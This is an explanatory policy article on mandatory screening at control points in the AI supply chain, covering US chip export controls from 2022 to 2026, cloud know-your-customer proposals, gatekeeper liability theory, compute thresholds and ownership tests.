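# Mandatory Screening at Control Points in the AI Supply Chain

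## The AI supply chain and what screening means

Mandatory screening enforces rules about artificial intelligence through the companies that supply it. A government requires these companies to check their customers, and to turn some of them away, report them, or ask for official permission before serving them. The requirement can apply to firms that sell AI chips, rent out computing power, offer access to a model or distribute apps. The most developed example is the US system of export controls on AI chips, which dates from October 2022 and aims mainly to slow China's military use of the technology.

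Almost no company makes an AI product entirely by itself; each buys chips, computing power or a finished model from another company. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations linked by supply, investment, ownership or partnership. In the paper, an organisation is "upstream" of another if it provides something the other needs for its AI work, and the recipient is "downstream". The count is rough because public documents leave out private deals and the search started from 36 large model developers. Still, nobody could inspect a network of that size firm by firm, so a regulator will look for points where many firms depend on a few suppliers.

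### From the chip factory to the phone

Suppose a nurse opens an app on her phone to translate a patient's letter. The app's supply chain begins in the Netherlands with ASML, which builds the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. No other company makes them, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). ASML sells the machines to chip factories, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips.

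Nvidia, AMD and a few other companies design those chips and pay TSMC to make them. Specialist firms often do the packaging and testing. The designer then sells the chips to server makers, which mount several in one machine with memory and networking and sell the machines to large buyers, either directly or through resellers. A reseller may sell to another reseller in a third country, and by then the designer and the server maker may not know who will use the machine.

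The servers go into a data centre. Some owners use all the capacity themselves, while cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent it to customers who use the chips remotely and may be on another continent. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are among the heaviest users, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together.

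From here on the product is software. A developer can keep the model on its own or a partner's servers and charge customers to send requests to it, which is called API access. Or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the trained parameters, or "weights", on a download site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can copy the model and run it. The company behind the translation app either pays a developer for API access or runs a downloaded model on rented servers. It then submits the app to Apple's or Google's app store, and the nurse installs it.

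Real supply chains are more complicated than this linear sequence. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and operates an app store. A duty triggered by a sale does not apply when a company supplies itself, because no sale takes place. Users' data also flows back upstream to improve the next model, which creates loops. Cen and colleagues therefore treat the supply chain as a network, in which a firm can be upstream in one deal and downstream in another.

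### Control points, gatekeepers and screening

A control point, which writers on AI policy often call a chokepoint, is a stage of the supply chain with so few firms that a rule applied to them reaches most users. Chip manufacture is the standard example. Sastry and colleagues estimated that TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the main kind of AI chip, in 2023, though these shares will have changed since.

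The firms at a control point must be few, and they must also be able to withhold what they supply. This is simple with chips. Whoever holds a chip can cut a user off by unplugging the network cable or the power, and processing time that one customer is using is unavailable to another. Data, algorithms and published models are harder to withhold because copying them costs almost nothing, and recalling the original does not recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues cite the example of RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. A developer can refuse a customer at any time if it keeps its model on a server, but it can no longer withhold the model once it has published the weights.

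A gatekeeper is a private firm that the law requires to screen others because it can withhold something they need. Screening means checking a customer, transaction or product against set criteria, before or during supply, with a duty to refuse, report or seek permission if the check fails. This definition excludes record-keeping, where a firm only files its customers' names, and company policy, where a firm checks customers but is free to decide what to do with the results.

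Opening a bank account is a familiar example of screening. The customer has to prove who they are. The bank checks the name against sanctions lists, asks corporate customers who owns them, and reports suspicious transactions. The checks on who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do are usually called know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The law gives banks part of the work of stopping money laundering because launderers need accounts. The police can also pursue launderers directly, but launderers hide and use false names, whereas a bank has an address, keeps records and can lose its licence.

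Direct enforcement, in which the state finds and punishes wrongdoers, has similar problems with AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that running a single copy of a trained model takes relatively little hardware, so an inspector is unlikely to find every computer that runs one. Some of those who misuse models will be criminals or foreign states, whom the threat of a penalty deters less. They conclude that governments also need rules at the development stage, and that computing power is the easiest input to monitor.

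Screening through a supplier also has drawbacks. Every honest customer must be checked too, and the supplier has reason to refuse doubtful cases because it is penalized for wrongly accepting a customer but rarely for wrongly refusing one. Companies made this complaint about the first US chip controls. One told the US government that small and medium-sized firms unable to follow the rules would "over-comply" and block lawful trade. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rules, but it still simplified the chip formula.

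The supplier also sees only part of what the customer does. An older US control on assisting foreign weapons programmes generally applied only to people who knew that their work served a forbidden purpose. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made such knowledge hard to obtain. The agency therefore began to require permission to support production of the most advanced chips in China, even where the supplier could not tell what the chips were for. A seller can find out what an item is and where it is going far more easily than why somebody wants it, and US chip rules rely heavily on those first two facts.

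### Legal terms and units

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The rules cover shipments out of the United States, resale from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover some goods that foreign factories make with US technology, which allows BIS to regulate chips made in Taiwan.

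A licence requirement forbids a transaction unless the government approves it first. How restrictive the requirement is depends on its review policy. A "presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" means the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) weighs each application on its facts.

Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. For export-control purposes, China includes Hong Kong but not Macau, so the chip rules usually name "Country Group D:5 or Macau", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A customer's ultimate parent is the company at the top of its chain of ownership. For example, a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company has its ultimate parent in a D:5 country. Since 2023, exporters of advanced chips have had to treat a sale to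 such a subsidiary based on the parent's location.

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's power: operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies). BIS writes it as

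TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of a combined step that multiplies two numbers and adds a third; the 2 is there because the industry counts that step as two operations. One of the control thresholds is a TPP of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits (600 × 8) or 300 trillion at 16 bits (300 × 16), and if a chip works at several bit lengths the highest result counts.

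A chip exactly at the threshold, working at 16 bits, performs at most 300 trillion operations a second, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take about 3.9 million chip-days, which is 40,000 such chips running for a little over three months or 50 running for about 211 years. Real chips fall short of their peak, so an actual run would need more chips or more time. A smuggled crate of chips therefore matters little for training a very large model, though it could be plenty for running one.

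### US rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The main steps in US policy came in this order.

- October 2022: BIS introduced a licence requirement for sending advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It placed controls on chip-making equipment at the same time.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the chip thresholds in terms of TPP, widened the list of destinations, and extended the licence requirement to buyers anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.
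- January 2024: the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to run identification programmes too, according to BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). A proposal binds nobody until the department issues a final rule.
- December 2024: BIS made further changes to the controls on chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
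- January 2025: BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or the AI Diffusion Rule, created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for recipients that BIS considered low-risk. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. The same month brought extra due-diligence procedures for chip factories and packaging firms, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
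- May 2025: two days before the compliance date, the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) promised a formal repeal and a replacement, without dates.
- January 2026: for certain chips bound for China and Macau, BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
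- November 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody had ever enforced, and extended licensing to chips for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies with a D:5 or Macau parent. In this rule BIS writes "super intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules have "AI", because of an executive order.

The May 2025 announcement changed the instruction to officials on the AI Diffusion Rule but not the text of the EAR, as Baker McKenzie explained in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. This remained the position for eighteen months, until the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster report that companies could not be sure whether some provisions that only restated earlier BIS guidance still applied. That uncertainty is awkward for a gatekeeper, which has to know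 what it is checking for. The November rule settled part of the question. It deleted the export classification for model weights and most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, but kept the worldwide reach of the controls over foreign-made advanced chips.

Most mandatory screening in the AI supply chain so far comes from export control law, which accounts for nearly every binding duty on this list. Its criteria are the item, the destination and the owner, which suit its purpose. Other laws could use the same gatekeepers with different criteria. A safety rule might require cloud providers to report very large training runs, an option Sastry and colleagues describe. Sanctions law can oblige a model developer to refuse a named person wherever that person lives, and consumer law could require an app store to check an app before listing it. The January 2024 cloud proposal was already partly outside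 export control. It was based on a 2021 executive order on foreign cyberattacks and an October 2023 order on AI, which directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers keep records when foreign customers use their services to train certain large AI models.

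## Choosing the stage at which to screen

Firms along the AI supply chain differ in what they know about their customers and what they can withhold from them. TSMC knows who designed a chip but not who will use it, while an app store operator knows what an app is supposed to do but nothing about the hardware behind it. A government therefore has to match the stage to the rule it wants to enforce. Two sets of tests help with this choice, one developed by legal scholars for gatekeepers in general and the other by AI policy researchers for computing power.

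### When a gatekeeper makes sense

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for a wrong that they did not commit but could have prevented. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud were among his main examples. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts can stop a fraudulent share sale without having any power to arrest anyone. Kraakman set four conditions for putting such a duty on a private party, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to the internet:

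- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties a state can practicably impose do not deter it.
- The gatekeepers lack good enough reasons of their own to prevent it.
- They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could buy from.
- Legal rules can get the gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties.

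These conditions rule out some uses of screening in AI. An ordinary fine may well deter a large company with offices and assets in the country, in which case the government doesn't need a gatekeeper. Screening is easier to justify for an anonymous operator abroad. Companies' own incentives to screen also vary. A model developer loses business if its product becomes known for abuse, whereas a chip reseller earns its margin whoever the buyer is.

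The condition about other suppliers has been the hardest to meet online. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a distributor of file-sharing software. Zittrain argues that the ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software, because the newest file-sharing networks often had no central website or service to shut down. Open-weight models raise the same difficulty.

Gatekeepers also differ in how much they have to know. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who have a long relationship with their clients and can monitor and influence them, and "whistleblowers", who report what they notice to the authorities. A chip seller that checks the buyer's country and owner acts as a bouncer. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and scans requests can act as a chaperone, which costs more and leaves more room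 for error.

Holding a company responsible for what it screens can also discourage it from screening. In 1995 a New York court held Prodigy, an online service, to a stricter standard of liability for its users' posts because it screened them. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might then prefer to screen less. Congress changed the law the next year.

A duty to screen may not be worth imposing, even on a gatekeeper capable of carrying it out. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that such a duty is justified only if, combined with direct penalties, it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to show. The post is about corporate fraud, where prosecutors can usually find the company. The argument is weaker where they cannot find the wrongdoer, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes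 the duty.

### Four properties of compute

Kraakman's conditions describe the gatekeeper, while Sastry and colleagues looked at what the gatekeeper supplies. They argued that four properties of compute make it suitable for regulation.

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity in one place. Microsoft's Iowa data centre, of the type that trained GPT-4, probably draws over 100 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. It is also quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, so a law can set a numerical limit. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, and new suppliers can't easily enter because the extreme ultraviolet machines alone took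 decades and billions of dollars to develop.

The paper rates the other ingredients of AI on the same four properties. Compute scores "high" on all of them. Data and algorithms are hard to detect. Skilled people are hard to measure, and they have rights to privacy and free association. A trained model scores high on concentration because few organisations can make a leading one. It scores low on detectability and quantifiability, and medium on excludability. The medium rating is an average, because a developer can cut off access to a model through its API but not to published weights.

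These ratings are the judgement of researchers who favour governing compute, and they apply mainly to large-scale work. Sastry and colleagues concede that small, specialised models can be dangerous too, and that developers can often compress a large model until it runs on ordinary hardware. Compute is easy to count, but this does little to support a rule about small-scale use.

### What the map of the supply chain adds

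A regulator also needs to know who the few suppliers are. The map by Cen and colleagues is the broadest attempt to find out. Their software ran Google searches on a starting list of model developers for each month from November 2022, and a language model extracted from the results who supplied, financed, owned or worked with whom. Merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that seldom appeared cut the map from about 9,700 organisations to 4,520, with 37,472 links between them. Of the 50 records they checked by hand, 45 were right in every field, one had a wrong status, and four rested on sources they could no longer check.

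They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities normally apply to sales. The index is the sum of the companies' squared shares of the total. Ten companies with a tenth each give 0.1, and dividing 1 by that index gives back the ten equal companies. For AI hardware the index is 0.054, so the 740 companies in that part of the network are about as concentrated as 18 equal ones. The equivalent figure is about 28 for models (out of 1,204 companies) and about 38 for data (out of 559). By this measure, hardware is the most promising place to look for a control point.

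These shares are of reported relationships, however, and Cen and colleagues expect revenue to be more concentrated. They also looked for chokepoints directly, by sorting organisations into groups that deal mostly with one another and counting each organisation's partners outside its group. Nvidia leads in hardware with 165 such partners, while AMD has 48. TSMC is eighth with 27, one behind OpenAI, and ASML is not in the top ten. Yet nobody can make the most advanced chips in quantity without TSMC and ASML. A firm can be irreplaceable and have few partners, so a regulator should not read this ranking as a list of control points. TSMC ranks first on another measure in the paper, which scores organisations by how far upstream they are.

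Public data has other gaps. The searches were in English and ran from San Francisco, and about 80% of the links, counted month by month, appear in only one document. Press releases announce partnerships between well-known companies but rarely describe the third reseller in a chain that ends in a warehouse, which is the information chip-control enforcers most want.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, and the top tenth of companies do hold a growing share of the links. But the number of companies with equal shares implied by the index has also gradually risen, and that number is a better guide to how many firms a regulator would have to supervise.

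### The stages compared

TSMC had 75% of the contract chipmaking market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 73% in the previous quarter, according to Counterpoint Research. That figure covers all kinds of chips, so it understates TSMC's share of the most advanced ones. Among chip designers, Nvidia still accounts for most of the world's AI compute, although the research group Epoch AI notes that Google now sells its own AI chips to outside customers such as Anthropic.

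According to Epoch AI, about half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips in 2023–2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Checking those five buyers takes little work but is unlikely to reveal much. Screeners have to focus on the smaller, less familiar buyers who account for the other half.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 28%, 21% and 14% of the cloud market at the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. These are shares of all cloud infrastructure spending, and the shares for AI work alone may differ. Further downstream, the number of companies is a better guide than market share. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have by far the most outside partners in the models part of Cen and colleagues' network, and Hugging Face is the only company in the top ten there that is mainly a download site.

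| Stage | Concentration | What the firm can see | What it can withhold | Way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip equipment and factories | ASML alone makes extreme ultraviolet machines; TSMC has 75% of contract chipmaking | Which factory or chip designer is ordering, and what | Machines, servicing, production | Older machines, at a cost in efficiency; Chinese factories |
| Chip designers | Nvidia has most of the market; AMD and Google also sell | The direct buyer, the quantity, the stated destination | New chips and technical support | Resellers; Chinese chips; second-hand chips |
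| Resellers | Many firms, mostly dealing in private | The next buyer and the delivery address | One shipment | Another reseller, perhaps in another country |
| Cloud providers | Three firms have 63% of all cloud spending | The account holder, the chips in use and for how long | Computing time, even in the middle of a job | Several providers at once; privately owned chips |
| Developers' APIs | A handful of leading developers | The account, the requests and the answers | Access, at any moment | False accounts; a rival developer; open-weight models |
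| Download sites | One dominant site, Hugging Face | The uploader, the files and their description | Hosting | Copies on other sites; file-sharing networks |
| App stores | Apple and Google on most phones outside China | The app's maker, its listing, its behaviour under review | Listing and updates | Websites; direct installation; features hidden from reviewers |
| Payment firms | Two big card networks, Visa and Mastercard, outside China | The merchant, its line of business, its sales | Card payments | Cryptocurrency; front companies; free apps with advertising |

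The table shows a trade-off. Companies near the top can refuse a customer who has almost nowhere else to go, but they know very little about what the customer will do. Companies further down know much more about the use but have less power to prevent it, because the user can switch to another model, site or app. Resellers have little knowledge and little power, but a chip rule still has to include them because they are often the only ones who meet the buyer.

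The ways around screening at the top of the supply chain are not trivial either. Sastry and colleagues report an argument that factories could make high-end chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, though much less efficiently. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, was closing the revenue gap with second-placed Samsung in mid-2026. That revenue includes sales of older kinds of chip, so it does not show how many AI chips SMIC can make.

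### A rule about training and a rule about images

Suppose a law requires anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to file a safety plan with a regulator first. As worked out earlier, a run of that size takes 40,000 chips about three months. ASML and TSMC can't help enforce this, because an order for chips doesn't show what the eventual owner will compute. Nvidia would notice somebody buying 40,000 chips, but the buyer might only want to run a chatbot that is already trained for its customers.

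The cloud provider is much better placed to screen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what providers already record for billing and fraud detection, including the type of chip, the hours of use, the network layout and the power drawn. Multiplying the hours by the chip's top speed gives an upper limit on the FLOP. The provider can also stop a run in progress. It would only have to check that the customer has the regulator's receipt for a safety plan, not judge the plan itself.

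A customer might try to hide a large training run by renting 4,000 chips from each of ten providers. Each provider would then see about 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the legal limit, and none would have to report if the duty began at the limit. To detect the run, providers would have to report use well below the limit, and a regulator would have to add the reports together. Splitting the run does have a drawback for the customer, because chips in different buildings exchange data more slowly.

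Providers also have to distinguish training from other heavy use. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, so large customers will often be doing something other than training. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. At that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could still be false positives. If a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 20 of them training runs, and the software is wrong about 5% of each kind, it will flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their work.

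Companies that own their chips have no cloud provider to screen them. This is a large exception, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But these companies are also rich and easy to find, and Kraakman would use ordinary penalties in such cases. The sensible design is probably a direct duty on developers, backed by screening at cloud providers for everyone who rents. A direct duty may be hard to verify, however. Ansari points out that the compute rules in the European Union and the former US reporting order relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

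The four properties of compute don't help enforce a rule against apps that turn photographs of real people into sexual images, because the rule depends on the app's purpose. Making one image takes very little compute, so a cloud provider can't identify such an app by how much compute the customer uses. The provider would see a small account running an image model, as thousands of lawful businesses do.

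The firms that can see that purpose are near the bottom of the table. A developer with an API can inspect the request and refuse it, although the app's maker may then switch to an open-weight model. A download site can take down a model adapted for such images, but not existing copies. An app store can check how the maker advertises the product, test it and remove it, and most casual users will not look for a replacement. A payment firm knows less about the images, but it can cut off the income of a website that doesn't need an app store.

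These operators are often hard to trace, so the case for using gatekeepers is stronger here than it was for the large developers. App stores look like the best first choice and payment firms the best second, since a maker who avoids the store by moving to the web usually still wants to be paid. The rule can make the service harder to find and less profitable, but none of these firms would stop a determined person with a downloaded model and a good home computer. The rule will also harm some lawful products, such as photo editors that look suspicious to a hurried reviewer.

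### Whether screening entrenches the gatekeepers

The main objection to screening at control points is that it makes powerful companies more powerful. Control points work because there are few firms at them, so a government that relies on them has an interest in keeping the number of firms small. Sastry and colleagues themselves list the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute.

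Part of the problem is cost. Suppose a screening department costs any cloud provider at least $5 million a year. That minimum is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that makes $6 billion a year, roughly the size of the AI cloud firm CoreWeave at the end of 2025, but a quarter of revenue for a new rival that makes $20 million.

The gatekeepers also compete with, or own shares in, the firms they would have to screen. In Cen and colleagues' data, Anthropic and Google appear together in 44 of 48 months, with Google as both an investor and a supplier. A cloud provider in that position has a reason to be lenient with a customer it has invested in and strict with one that competes with its own models.

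The regulator also comes to depend on the gatekeepers. It learns about customers from their reports, and it can hardly shut down a provider that hospitals and ministries use to run their systems. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes a promising tool for regulators who are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed duty creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Discussions of gatekeeping also tend to overlook the people being screened. Laidlaw's *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (2010) criticises the tradition that began with Kraakman for treating them as sources of misconduct and paying little attention to their rights.

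Defenders of screening reply that the cloud market was already concentrated. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reports that the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rose from 61% to 63% in the two years to late 2025, while the US plan to make cloud providers identify foreign customers was still only a proposal. CoreWeave went from almost nothing to the top ten in the same period. So screening does not explain the size of the big three, and newcomers can still gain a place in the market. This is a fair answer to the claim that screening causes concentration, but it provides little evidence of how much a binding duty would add to it.

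The design of the rules can reduce some of the remaining problems. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale compute, which would spare most small customers and many small providers. They also want governments to review the controls periodically and attach procedural safeguards. If the government sets the criteria and a refused customer can appeal to a public body, the gatekeeper is less able to favour its friends. These measures work best for simple checks, such as whether a buyer is on a list or has a receipt for a safety plan, and less well for a chaperone, whose usefulness depends on its own judgement.

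The regulator's dependence on gatekeepers is harder to fix. It is worst where a single firm controls a stage, as ASML does, and milder in the cloud, where a regulator can compare providers' reports. Competition authorities in Britain and the United States have been looking for ways to increase competition in some of these markets. If they succeed, each gatekeeper will have less leverage, but the government will have more gatekeepers to supervise, and customers refused by one will have more alternatives to try.

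## Writing the screening duty

Once legislators have chosen a stage of the supply chain, they must specify which firms there have to screen, what triggers a check, which facts the check must establish, and how sure a firm must be before it serves a customer. They also need rules for customers who fail the check, for record-keeping, and for firms that screened properly but still served the wrong customer.

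The most complete draft of a screening duty for AI is the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), which would require US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. It has not become binding, but it has a clause for nearly all of these choices. The EAR, which are binding, leave much more to the firm's judgement.

### Who must screen

The cloud proposal covers any US firm that offers processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. It includes free trials and rentals of whole physical machines. Because the definition covers small web-hosting companies as well as Amazon, the department let each provider fit its programme to its size and risks.

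A screening duty is harder to apply to resellers, because the firm that deals with the customer may be in another country. The Department of Commerce planned to reach resellers through their suppliers. A US provider would have to make each foreign reseller keep a written programme for identifying customers. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, it would have to drop that reseller within 30 days.

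The EAR bind the foreign reseller directly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. Liability therefore often falls on a reseller that US courts cannot easily reach, rather than on a company they can. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company on its own, but an arrest requires an indictment and an extradition.

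BIS tried another method in its January 2026 rule on chips for China, which makes screening by the buyer a condition of sale. According to the text in the Federal Register, the final recipient must run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

A duty to screen customers does not cover a company that supplies itself. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggested that large technology companies might monitor and record their internal use as they would a customer's.

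### What sets off a check

The simplest trigger is an event that the firm can't miss, such as a sale or the opening of an account. But a duty that covers only some customers can still require a check on all of them. Under the cloud proposal, a provider would verify foreign customers before opening their accounts. To find out who is foreign, it would first have to ask whether each customer and each of its major owners was American.

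A check at the start also misses later changes. In one of the department's examples, a US company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client and discovers partway through that the model will be far more capable than planned. The duty to report begins at that point. Similarly, although BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres counts the exporter's knowledge as of the time of the transaction, Morrison Foerster note that a later change of use can require a new licence, even from somebody who took no part in the original sale.

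How widely the trigger reaches matters more than it may seem, because prohibited customers are rare. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are prohibited. Its screening detects 90% of the prohibited customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 90 customers rightly and 9,999 wrongly (1% of 999,900), so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

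d × P / (d × P + f × (N − P)),

where N is the number of customers, P the number who are prohibited, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

Now suppose a trigger, such as a minimum order size, narrows the pool to 1,000 customers, of whom 50 are prohibited. With the same error rates, screening correctly flags 45 of them and wrongly flags about 10 other customers, so more than four in five flags are correct. To make even half the flags correct in the full pool, the provider would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%, or one innocent customer in 11,000.

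However, the narrow trigger catches only 45 of the 100 prohibited customers, compared with 90 under universal screening, because half of them never enter the pool. The small customers outside the pool hardly matter if the rule is about training very large models and the trigger is order size, but they matter as much as any others if the rule is about a harm that one person can do with one copy of a model.

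A provider could instead screen everyone and put the flagged customers through a second check. If that check had the same error rates, 81 prohibited customers and about 100 innocent ones would remain flagged. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and two databases that copy the same company register will usually contain the same errors.

### Drawing a line

Legislators often limit what a law covers with a numerical threshold, which leaves little to judgement. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue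 threshold. These laws regulate developers and don't require suppliers to screen anyone, but a screening duty could use the same thresholds.

A numerical threshold lets a firm work out for itself whether the duty applies. It spares small customers, and the parties to a dispute can argue about a calculation rather than someone's state of mind. But it misses dangers that do not grow with the quantity being measured. A small model trained on hazardous biological data may worry a regulator more than a large one that writes advertisements. The EU partly allows for this. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not present systemic risks, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as presenting them.

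A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and fall below California's threshold. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the government to reassess the threshold periodically, in consultation with industry. The Department of Commerce went further and put no compute threshold in its proposal. It gave a rough model size of at least tens of billions of parameters and described the dangerous abilities it was concerned about, but left the precise technical conditions to later interpretive rules. That makes the conditions easy to change, but a provider could not have started building a detection system from the draft.

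A threshold's unit matters as well as its number. Training FLOP accumulate over months, whereas the provider can see the capacity of rented chips on the first day. BIS's November 2026 rule uses capacity, with a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. A customer that rents 4,000 chips of 4,800 TPP each has 19,200,000 TPP in total, which exceeds BIS's threshold as soon as the chips are switched on, whatever the customer does with them. If the customer trains one model continuously at the chips' theoretical 16-bit peak, it will pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after a little over three months and California's 10²⁶ after more than two and a half years.

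A threshold based on capacity gives early warning but covers many customers who aren't training anything. A threshold based on training is closer to what safety laws address, but the provider has to know that the work is training and that it all belongs to one model. Egan and Heim preferred a threshold based on total operations, since providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours to operations.

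The two units also treat numerical precision differently. TPP multiplies operations by bit length, so a chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 has the same TPP either way. California's law counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer who switches to 8 bits on such a chip will reach the law's threshold in half the time.

### Identity, ownership and end use

Under the cloud proposal, a provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses it connects from. The provider would then verify the customer's identity through documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who that was. The list doesn't include what the customer wants the computers for, which the department planned to learn only for large training runs, through separate reports.

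A seller learns little from a corporate customer's identity alone, because anyone can register a new company. Suppose a rule forbids sales to companies in China, and a Beijing firm sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, which sets up another in Malaysia to place the order. A seller that checks the buyer's address will find Malaysia, and one that checks its direct parent will find Singapore. US chip rules therefore use the ultimate-parent test, which follows the chain of ownership to the top and leads to Beijing however many companies lie between.

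Other rules depend on whether a particular person or company owns the customer. The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified US goods. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that the list's restrictions long applied to a listed company's branches but not to its separately incorporated subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore keep buying through a subsidiary unless BIS listed the subsidiary too. In September 2025 BIS moved to close this gap with its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, usually called the Affiliates Rule, which automatically restricts any company at least 50% owned by listed companies.

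The 50% test counts indirect holdings and adds together the stakes of listed owners, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set out when it first suspended the rule. If one listed company owns 30% of a customer and another owns 25%, the customer is restricted. The restriction also passes down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, then C is restricted, even though the listed company's effective share of C is only a quarter. But a listed owner can formally avoid the test by reducing its stake from 50% to 49%.

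The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule after six weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, according to the law firm Fenwick, the list-based restrictions apply only to listed entities and addresses. A seller of advanced AI chips must check for a Chinese ultimate parent, while for a seller of other goods, a subsidiary of an Entity List company may not be automatically off limits. Fenwick also reports that the rule was hard to follow for businesses without ready access to ownership data, and every ownership test has this problem.

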